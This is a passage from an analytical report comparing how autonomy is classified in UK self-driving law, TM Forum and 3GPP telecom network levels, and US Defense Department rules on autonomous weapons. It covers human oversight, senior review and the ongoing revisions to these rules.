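The Law Commissions considered SAE levels and decided not to use them. They wanted a rule that an authority could verify, but an SAE level depends on the designer's intention. They also found that people, including some who worked in the field, understood the levels differently.

They thought the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 especially unsuitable for law, partly because cars at either level may make the same stop in their lane. They were also troubled by the role of the Level 3 user, who has to react to a burst tyre without an alert. Even fully engaged drivers often panic and brake hard, which makes matters worse. In the United States, 612 people died in incidents involving tyre blow-outs in 2019.

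The commissioners wanted a single clear boundary based on attention. Human factors research had found that people are worse at passively watching a task than at doing it, so the law should not hold people responsible for hazards after telling them they may look away. Under the commissioners' test, a feature is self-driving if it can drive safely and legally even when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The feature may still ask a person to take over, but the request must use signals that people can see, hear and feel, and must leave enough time to respond. If nobody responds, the car must at least come to a controlled stop.

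A substantial minority of consultation respondents wanted a stricter test, which would require the car to stop safely outside any active lane. The Law Commissions replied that some British motorways use every lane for traffic, so this would demand more of a machine than of a human driver. The Commissions had first proposed that a car could count as self-driving while a person watched it from a control room, but respondents persuaded them to apply the same test whether the person is inside or outside the vehicle.

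Parliament followed this approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". The transport secretary therefore has to judge the vehicle's capability, whereas under driving levels the maker does. Each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the feature passes the test, how to turn it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge".

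An authorised self-driving entity, which might be the carmaker or a software developer, must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must also be of good repute and financial standing. A single traffic infraction by the vehicle gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company can also face civil penalties, and concealing information relevant to safety may be a crime, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). Vehicles that make journeys without a user-in-charge also need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems on the way.

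The user-in-charge is a person who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it while the feature drives. She has immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. Suppose the car issues a transition demand that gives her ten seconds to take over. If it breaks the speed limit in the sixth second, she commits no offence, though the company may face a sanction. Once the ten seconds are over, she is responsible as the driver even if she hasn't touched the wheel, but the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* preserves her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. Throughout the journey, she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

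It is debatable how far this scheme departs from J3016. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* treats the self-driving test as covering, in effect, Levels 3 to 5. The Law Commissions called J3016's distinction between supporting a driver and replacing one "crucial", and the Act is based on the same distinction. The Act's two kinds of feature also look much like Levels 3 and 4, since one needs a person who is ready to drive and the other does not.

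This reply is right about the main boundary, but the categories don't match exactly. The commissioners described their test as stricter than Level 3, because a feature fails if it relies on the user to notice a burst tyre. They called it less strict than Level 4, because the case for a feature's safety may depend on a person responding to a transition demand. Under J3016, the person in the seat can sleep while a Level 4 motorway feature drives. In Britain, a feature that completes only the motorway part of a journey would normally need a user-in-charge, and the Department for Transport expects that person to stay awake in the driving seat, a duty that Level 4 does not impose.

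None of this applied to cars on British roads in late 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft from June to September 2026 and plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Until then, a 2018 law applies, under which ministers list vehicles that can drive themselves and insurers pay victims directly for accidents those vehicles cause.

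### What the laws kept from J3016

Lawmakers have used the roles in the driving levels more than any other part. The UN rules, German law and the British Act all distinguish a driver who must watch the road from a person who need only respond to an alert, and this distinction usually determines who is responsible when the car breaks a traffic rule. Lawmakers also kept fallback but had to make it far more specific, adding a minimum handover time, a required stop and, in Britain, a moment at which responsibility passes to the person.

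The operational design domain has gained the most legal force. The Chinese permits defined it as a list of roads and a speed limit, and a British user-in-charge would lose her immunity if she tampered with the car to use the feature outside that domain.

The level number itself matters much less. The US order, French law and China's standards use it as a short way to say which systems a rule covers, but the British Act and the draft Chinese law draw a similar boundary in words. Lawmakers who used the number still had to write the duties separately. Many lawmakers also stopped relying on the manufacturer's own classification and now require an approval authority or a minister to be satisfied that the car can do what its maker intended.

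## Telecom network levels: dividing the work task by task

TM Forum's six network levels follow the driving levels closely in form. Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues (2019), who introduced them in the white paper *Autonomous Networks*, wanted each level to clarify "what role (if any) operators have in performing the dynamic network operations task", which is nearly J3016's wording. Some names also match, such as "conditional" at Level 3 and "high" at Level 4. But a network has no driver, and its level depends on which kinds of work the staff still do.

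### Five kinds of task

3GPP use the same five kinds of task as TM Forum. 3GPP's *Concepts and background*, a chapter of its specification TS 28.100, has fuller definitions:

- **Execution:** carrying out an operation, such as restarting a base station
- **Awareness:** collecting and cleaning data about the network, such as alarms and performance figures
- **Analysis:** working out what the data mean, predicting what will happen next and recommending a response
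- **Decision:** evaluating the possible operations and settling on one
- **Intent handling:** translating a goal into detailed operations or rules, then reporting whether the network has met it

3GPP's chapter *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* assigns each kind of task to people, the system or both. The table in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) makes the same assignments.

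| Level (3GPP name) | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 1, assisted | Shared | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| 2, preliminary | System | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |
| 3, intermediate | System | System | Shared | Shared | Human |
| 4, advanced | System | System | System | System | Shared |
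| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

As the levels rise, the system takes over execution first and intent last. At Level 2, the network carries out every operation, but people still make all the decisions. In TM Forum's 2019 table, people also did all the analysis at Level 2. Under the current table, a network where people do all the analysis reaches only Level 1.

"Shared" in the 3GPP table covers very different arrangements, because 3GPP leaves the pattern of collaboration to each scenario. It would include both a machine that waits for approval and one that acts unless someone stops it, which are separate steps on the undersea scale.

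3GPP also notes that a human-reviewed decision overrides the system's own decision at every level, including Level 5. Moving up the scale therefore reduces the work people do but, at least formally, leaves their authority unchanged.

The table also has no column for fallback, although networks need it. *RAN Fault Management Level Assessment*, from the Taiwanese operator Chunghwa Telecom, describes a system that predicts which base stations will develop software faults and restarts them at three in the morning. If a restart fails, an alarm notifies the maintenance staff. Relying on staff in this way doesn't affect the network's level, though it would be decisive in driving.

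### Repairing a fault, from Level 1 to Level 4

Suppose the optical link to a mobile mast is failing. At Level 0, staff do everything from reading the alarms to applying the fix. The version of the 3GPP specification on iTecSpec lists what the system takes over at each higher level.

At Level 1, the system collects some of the alarms and performance data, filters out unneeded alarms, and carries out recovery steps that staff have specified. Engineers still have to recognise faults, locate them and choose the remedy.

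At Level 2, the system recognises the fault by itself and works out which part of the network it is in, for example the link rather than the mast. It also gathers all the relevant data and carries out all the recovery actions. Engineers find the root cause and decide what to do about it.

At Level 3, the system takes over root cause analysis. For certain faults it also predicts the failure, compares remedies and chooses one. This is the first level at which the system makes any of the decisions, and it does so under rules that people have written.

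At Level 4, prediction, root cause analysis and the choice of remedy no longer need a person. In certain scenarios the system also writes its own rules to meet a goal, such as a limit on how long a mast may be out of service, and checks whether it succeeded. People can specify in advance how it should handle such goals. The system works without that guidance only at Level 5, where human supervision becomes optional.

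These steps leave out the physical work. A technician still replaces a broken circuit board at Level 4. TM Forum expects robots to do this only at Level 5, and only in principle. Its target for Level 4 fault management also keeps manual review for certain automatic repairs and for "high-risk" commands. A Level 4 network may therefore operate with or without a person approving its most dangerous actions.

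### One scenario at a time

A rating applies to one scenario, which TM Forum defines as a type of operation in a particular part of the network. For example, fault management in the radio access network (RAN), the masts and base stations that phones connect to, is a separate scenario from fault management in the core network, which links those masts to each other and to the internet. In TM Forum's table, Level 4 applies to "select scenarios" and Level 5 to all of them.

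A rating can have a narrow scope. In June 2026 the Australian network company NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson obtained a Level 4 rating for keeping one service running on NBN's fixed wireless network. The system deals with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), it predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The rating doesn't cover how NBN handles other faults, or who is on call for events outside that flow.

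TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reports that the Malaysian operator DNB, also working with Ericsson, obtained a Level 4 rating for RAN fault management in November 2026. Both operators are therefore rated Level 4, but for different tasks.

3GPP also distinguishes scenarios by how much of the network they span. Work that crosses from the radio network into the transport network is harder to automate than work that stays within one of them, because the separate systems have to coordinate. An operator's overall level is supposed to be a "comprehensive reflection" of its separate ratings, but the framework gives no formula for combining them.

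### From questionnaire to score

*Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) describes TM Forum's assessment method. An operator first chooses a service, a network technology and a type of operation to evaluate. Its staff then answer a questionnaire on the tasks involved. Each answer earns points, each task has a weight, and the score is the weighted average.

For radio faults, the operator uses TM Forum's *GB1059A RAN Fault Management Questionnaire v2.0.0* (2024), which has up to four answers per question, from A (most autonomous) to D (least). TM Forum recommend that support engineers and automation experts take part. China Mobile (2025) published its answers together with the weights and points:

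| Task | Weight | Answer | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling intent | 10% | B | 3 | 0.30 |
| Collecting data and filtering alarms | 10% | A | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Predicting faults | 15% | A | 4 | 0.60 |
| Identifying faults and their impact | 20% | A | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| Locating the cause | 20% | A | 4 | 0.80 |
| Generating solutions | 10% | A | 4 | 0.40 |
| Evaluating and deciding | 10% | A | 4 | 0.40 |
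| Implementing the solution | 5% | A | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **3.83** |

A second operator might give the same answers, except that its engineers evaluate every remedy and make every decision by hand. China Mobile's document doesn't give the points for the lowest answers, but if this one earns zero, the score falls by 0.40, to 3.43. If engineers also carry out every repair by hand, and that answer also earns zero points, the score falls to 3.24.

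These two operators would rate much lower under the level table. A network in which people make all the decisions can't be above Level 2, and one in which they also carry out all the repairs can't be above Level 0. The table requires every kind of task to reach the standard for the level, whereas in the questionnaire, good marks for collecting and analysing data can make up for a task that the system doesn't do at all. A score of 3.43 therefore doesn't show who has which role. ISO/SAE rule out fractional driving levels for the same reason.

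Evaluating and implementing solutions, the tasks with which a network can do the most damage, together make up 15% of the total weight, while identifying and locating faults make up 40%. This weighting may be reasonable if the purpose is to measure how much labour the system saves.

The questionnaires also differ between scenarios, so a 3.6 in one doesn't describe the same division of work as a 3.6 in another. Judging by China Mobile (2025)'s results for Guangdong province, the questionnaire for core network faults has no question on intent, although intent is the task people still share with the system at Level 4. In China Mobile's *GB1059L RAN Network Quality Optimization*, the best answer is worth 4 points for most tasks but only 2 for implementing changes. A perfect set of answers would average 3.7 under the stated weights, but the published total is 3.95, so the tool presumably rescales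 the result.

### Who does the assessing

Operators assess their own autonomy levels. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, pointed out the weakness in this at a TM Forum event in 2024, predicting that every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025 "unless there's external review", according to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*.

TM Forum introduced a review service in June 2025 (TM Forum, *DTW Ignite*, 2025). Evaluators trained by TM Forum submit an operator's answers and evidence, and TM Forum checks them. TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on the Philippine operator Globe illustrates how strict the checks are. Globe claimed a score of 3.41 for radio faults and received 3.23. It had claimed the top answer on intent for most kinds of fault, but the reviewer found a well-automated chain from alarm to repair order and no sign that the system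 worked from a stated business goal.

The reviewer was more lenient about expired security keys. Globe's evidence showed only that the system warns someone, but the reviewer still gave Globe the top answer for deciding on a remedy.

Globe's assessment also weights each kind of fault by how often it occurs. Power failures and other environmental faults count for 70% and communications faults for 13%. A person still has to confirm the remedy for communications faults, so Globe got a B instead of an A on two tasks, generating solutions and deciding, which together have a weight of 20%. If an A is worth one point more than a B, as the highest scores in China Mobile's table suggest, this requirement lowers the overall score by only 0.026, so readers can't tell from that score that a person still has to confirm some remedies.

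TM Forum found its own tool too subjective and high-level, even with reviews, and is working on improvements, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

### Where operators stand

Two dozen operators, including Orange, Telefónica and MTN, tried the tool in 2024. In the second phase of that pilot, the average score for fault management was 2.8 in the radio network and 2.5 in the core. TM Forum called these scores relatively low, given that some of the operators had promised to reach Level 4 by 2025.

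The number of reviewed scores has since grown quickly. TM Forum awarded 35 certificates to 21 operator networks at one event in November 2025, according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025). It awarded more than 35 at the successor event a year later, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). Each certificate covers a single scenario, and not all are for Level 4.

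Operators are further behind company-wide. TM Forum reported in March 2026 that most were between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

Other estimates are lower. In *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, the consultancy Bain, which works with TM Forum, analysed self-assessments by 45 operators. It found an average level of 3.7 for the scenarios tested in 2025 but placed most operators at Levels 1 to 2 across all their work. Fierce Network reported that a study by Accenture, another consultancy, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1.

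Part of the difference between 3.7 and "Levels 1 to 2" is probably because operators choose which scenarios to assess, and Bain found that the leaders start with the easier ones. The averages also vary by task. Bain reports 3.9 for saving energy but only 1.9 for changing the network's equipment or configuration, where systems from several suppliers have to work together.

People also remain involved in the most automated networks. According to Telecoms Tech News, the research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. TM Forum concedes that some operators may never want Level 5 because they may not be willing to exclude people completely.

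### A scale for measuring progress

The 3GPP framework and TM Forum's assessment attach no duties to their levels. They don't require an operator at Level 4 to keep an engineer on call, record approvals or report failures, and an operator that scores badly faces no penalty. The closest thing to an obligation is the Autonomous Networks Manifesto. By August 2026, 95 operators and technology companies had committed through it to a shared framework and a common way of measuring progress. Telecom regulators or the parties to a supply contract could still use the levels, as lawmakers did with driving levels in traffic law, but they would have to write the duties themselves.

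There is a good case that this is not a failing, because the levels were made for a different purpose. IG1252 is part of what TM Forum calls a maturity model, a scale on which an organisation measures its progress towards a goal. According to TM Forum's *IG1392 Autonomous Networks Levels Evaluation Whitepaper v1.0.0* (2024), the assessment is meant to help operators find improvements quickly and to give them the comparisons with their peers that they want. An average is useful for those purposes, and a manager who wants to know what to automate next can look up the separate answers.

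A higher number is better on a maturity scale, whereas J3016 says that its numbers don't rank systems by merit. 3GPP describes the "ultimate goal" as a network that governs itself with minimal or no human intervention. The scoring therefore treats "manual confirmation is required" as the second-best answer, B, for locating the cause, generating solutions and deciding. If China Mobile had an engineer confirm all three, and each B were worth 3 points, its score would drop from 3.83 to 3.43. Complying with a rule that required such confirmation would therefore lower an operator's score.

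Even at a perfect 4.0, people confirm the targets and policies that the system proposes, because the top answer on intent includes that step. But the score doesn't depend on who confirms them, how carefully, or what happens if that person refuses.

In 2019, Boasman-Patel and colleagues wanted clear rules on who has the right to set the policies that automated processes follow, under what conditions the processes act, and where each policy applies. The level table does not include these rules. TM Forum has since dealt with control separately, through advice that operators can follow at any level. In September 2026 it urged them to limit the authority of AI agents and to verify what the agents do, according to Daws in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (2026).

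## Weapons categories: who selects the target and who can stop the attack

The US military has fewer categories for weapons than the telecom industry has for networks, but its categories have greater consequences. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the Department of Defense develops them, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. Whether a weapon needs this approval depends mainly on who selects its targets. In public debate, people mostly use other terms, based on whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.

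### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the series of decisions that leads from detecting a target to attacking it. Suppose a missile battery guards an air base, and its radar picks up an incoming missile. If the battery can't fire until an officer approves, the officer is in the loop. If it fires by itself but the officer can watch and stop it, she is on the loop. If it fires by itself and nobody can intervene in time, people are out of the loop. The change from "in" to "on" is the same as the change from step 5 to step 6 of the undersea scale.

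These terms combine the question of whether a person approved the attack with the question of whether a person can still stop it. An officer who fires a guided missile at a ship has approved the attack, so she is in the loop. But if nobody can redirect the missile after launch, she is out of the loop as soon as she fires it.

It is also unclear what counts as one attack. An officer who approves a strike on a column of ten tanks has approved every attack if the column counts as one target, but not if each tank counts separately.

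### The three US categories

The US categories come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They depend on target selection, which the directive defines as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. For example, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drones in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields could change course after losing their radio link, recognise targets and detonate by themselves, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens.

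Once switched on, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. Some of these weapons, called operator-supervised autonomous weapons, are designed to let an operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

| US category | Who selects the target | Can a person stop the attack? | Nearest loop term | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
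| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Not necessarily | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon | Yes, by design | On the loop | Yes, except for certain defensive or non-lethal uses |
| Other autonomous | Weapon | Not necessarily | Out of the loop | Yes, except for certain non-lethal uses |

Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The second match is closer. The first fails for "fire and forget" missiles, which the directive counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can stop them after launch. It also fails for target groups, because an operator who selects a formation of tanks doesn't have to approve the attack on each tank.

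The label "out of the loop" fits its category least closely. A weapon that selects its own targets might have a radio link that a person could use to call it back, but lack the full design for supervision that the middle category requires.

The directive also excludes some weapons that arguably fit its definition of autonomy. It doesn't apply to mines, which explode without anyone choosing their victims, or to cyber weapons, however independently they work.

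### No requirement for a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve individual attacks, and its review process exists so that officials can authorise weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The text therefore doesn't support a Pentagon official's claim, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

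The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon. That is true of every weapon in the three categories, so "in the loop" in this sense does not distinguish a missile that needs approval to attack from a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself.

This misunderstanding affected a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which declined to let the military use its products for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected that limit on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be right, but the directive had never banned these weapons, so Anthropic's condition was stricter than the government's own policy.

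It is less clear whether the US uses such weapons to attack. Just Security read the directive as meaning that the military doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It found no reports to the contrary, but also no direct statement from the department that it isn't deploying them.

### Senior review, exemptions and testing

The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

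The first review covers the design and the plans. For example, officials must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. Officials also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

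Plans are enough for the first review, but by the second, demonstrations must have shown that the controls, training and tactics let people exercise judgement over the use of force, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. For example, a weapon approved for the open sea might need a new review before anyone uses it in a harbour, whereas a car keeps its driving level when it moves to a harder road within its domain.

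Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are supposed to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again if they target only objects
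- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The category alone therefore doesn't determine whether a weapon needs review. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under supervision is exempt, but the same gun would need approval if the navy meant it to select people as targets or to attack a distant port. The second and third exemptions make sense for weapons that have only seconds to respond and whose targets are mostly other weapons. They also give developers a reason to describe a weapon as defensive or semi-autonomous. As a partial safeguard, the department's purchasing rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon in other ways without specific approval.

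The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver provision doesn't cover the directive's testing section or its standard on human judgement.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons face the same testing requirements. Both must go through realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After the initial operational tests, further changes need testing to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

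In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon office that sets standards for operational tests and approves test plans for major programmes. Its authorised civilian positions were to fall from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, although staffing later recovered in part. The testing requirements have stayed the same, but fewer people are available to check whether programmes meet them.

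### The human judgement standard

Every weapon under the directive must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. This standard applies even to semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that are exempt from senior review.

The standard covers commanders as well as operators, so a commander who decides where to send an autonomous weapon, for how long and against which kind of target may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody approves the individual strike. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it supports the standard with more specific duties that an inspector could check. The controls must clearly indicate which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, give the operator feedback on the weapon's status, and provide a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. The armed services must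 certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement.

"Meaningful human control" is the main rival phrase in the international debate. The argument for it is that judgement can end too early. A commander might think carefully before launching a weapon that searches an area for six hours, but be unable to react when a refugee convoy enters the area in the fifth hour. "Control" suggests that a person must still be able to affect what the weapon does after launch. This may also make it easier to hold that person responsible for harm, because they could have prevented it.

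The case for "judgement" is that control can be useless without it. An operator who can stop a weapon but doesn't know what it is aiming at has no good basis for deciding whether to stop it. Judgement also sometimes protects civilians more than control does. A missile that nobody can recall, fired at a target that an officer has studied for days, may be less dangerous to them than a weapon that someone steers in haste.

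Just Security considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the US wording. It reports that the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the US wording was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. Just Security lists the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail among the factors that matter.

The US reply is reasonable, because a rule that suits a planned strike on a bridge would be fatal for a ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile. But it justifies only a standard that varies with the circumstances, and such a standard can still have fixed minimums, such as a record of why the weapon selected each target. Without any minimums, it's hard for an outsider to show that the military has breached the standard. The senior review partly makes up for this, because named officials must decide whether the level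 of judgement is appropriate for a particular weapon. Exempt weapons don't go through that review, though the standard still applies to them.

### A radar hunter from the 1990s

By the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. According to Just Security, it was arguably autonomous under the US definition. Its task is simple compared with a modern AI system's, since it can find a radar by its transmissions. But a crew that sends such a drone to search an area for any enemy radar has chosen only a type of target. Under the directive, a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group, so the drone selects the target.

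If the crew instead launched it at one radar station they had already located, the drone would be much closer to a semi-autonomous homing missile. The directive allows missiles that lock on to a target after launch to count as semi-autonomous if the tactics for using them maximise the chance that the seeker finds only the selected targets. The boundary between the two categories can therefore depend on what the crew know and how large an area they let the weapon search. The directive sets no maximum for that area or for the length of the search.

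### A drone fielded below its capability

Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would put the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

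A drone that could select and engage targets on its own but has orders not to seems to fit the directive's definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive makes this case harder than necessary because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do.

The rules on review mostly resolve the problem. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless the military intends to use only the semi-autonomous mode or another exemption applies. As with driving levels, the intended use matters more than the software. With the drone, however, a change of orders could be enough to change the category. The directive therefore forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it into one, without specific approval.

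Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a person or the weapon selected a target, since the wreckage wouldn't necessarily show it. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that hunted retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person carries out the drones' precision strikes.

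### A target group that scatters

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The directive lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous at launch. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

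Who selects the targets probably depends largely on how the drones recognise the tanks. If the aircraft has followed each tank since the formation broke up and sends the tanks' positions to the drones, the drones are still attacking the tanks the commander selected. If the drones look for anything that resembles a tank within a few kilometres, they are choosing targets by type, which makes them autonomous in practice. They might then attack a tank that was never in the formation, or one whose crew is trying to surrender.

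However the definition is settled, the directive requires all covered weapons to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to end it or request operator input. A swarm that has lost its formation should therefore request new instructions or, if the enemy is jamming its radio, call off the attack. Similarly, a car that leaves its operational design domain has to reach a safe stop. The swarm can follow this rule only if someone has programmed it to detect that the formation no longer exists.

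### Software that commands other weapons

The US military already uses AI software that helps find targets but is not itself a weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the war in Iran through the Maven Smart System. ARI argues that the most urgent problem is the use of modern AI in a wider range of military operations, rather than autonomy itself.

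If the software suggests a target and an officer approves it, the directive treats the officer as having selected the target, even if the officer has thirty suggestions to approve in an hour and no time to check them. A missile that then flies to the target is therefore semi-autonomous at most and needs no senior review, and the software is outside the directive's scope. According to NOTUS, the practice of approving targets suggested by software came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that reportedly outdated data had labelled as a military facility. A person's approval is only as reliable as the information behind it, which the weapon's category doesn't describe.

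If the software sends its choices straight to armed drones, the classification is much less certain. The drones attack only the targets they receive, so they don't select targets themselves, as an autonomous weapon would. But they can't be semi-autonomous either, because an operator has to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and the directive defines an operator as a person. The sensible solution is to treat the software and the drones together as one autonomous weapon system. If officials assessed them separately, they could conclude that the software isn't a weapon and the drones don't select targets, and nobody would review the combination.

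Just Security calls on the Pentagon to clarify the status of AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, since they may not fit definitions written for a single weapon. For these systems, a reviewer would need to trace a target from the first sensor reading to the strike and find the point, if any, at which a person chose it.

### The rules under revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in the memorandum NSPM-11 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September. Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, that the government had still not published a new version by late September. None appears to have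 become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version, although the Pentagon could have changed its policy without publishing it.

Hegseth announced in September that the Pentagon would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

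Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add specific requirements. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, end its attack and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to give its controllers monitoring data, and the data and logic behind its choice of targets would have to be recorded.

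The draft would also make the senior review a legal requirement and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, adopts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

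As NOTUS points out, the defence bill still doesn't describe what appropriate human judgement would look like. But it would make at least part of the standard enforceable, because an investigator can check whether a target record is missing or a weapon lacks manual control. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the task of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by legislating on the central role of people in decisions to use force. The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill when NOTUS reported on it, before the September deadline.

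### The October report on AI projects

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. The projects' purposes included identifying targets and processing surveillance. The GAO compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 memo on responsible AI, such as verification and real-time monitoring. It did not audit their compliance with Directive 3000.09.

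Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the memo, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These answers may be partly explained by some projects being at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

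The results still matter for weapons, because the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. A working group set up under the 2021 memo wrote that strategy. If a weapon's developers don't know whether anyone will monitor it, the senior reviewers should refuse to let the military field it, but they wouldn't review an exempt weapon. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told NPR that the 2021 document was a memo, not a department instruction, though the department had signalled that staff should implement it.

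### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Decisions need consensus, so any country can block them.

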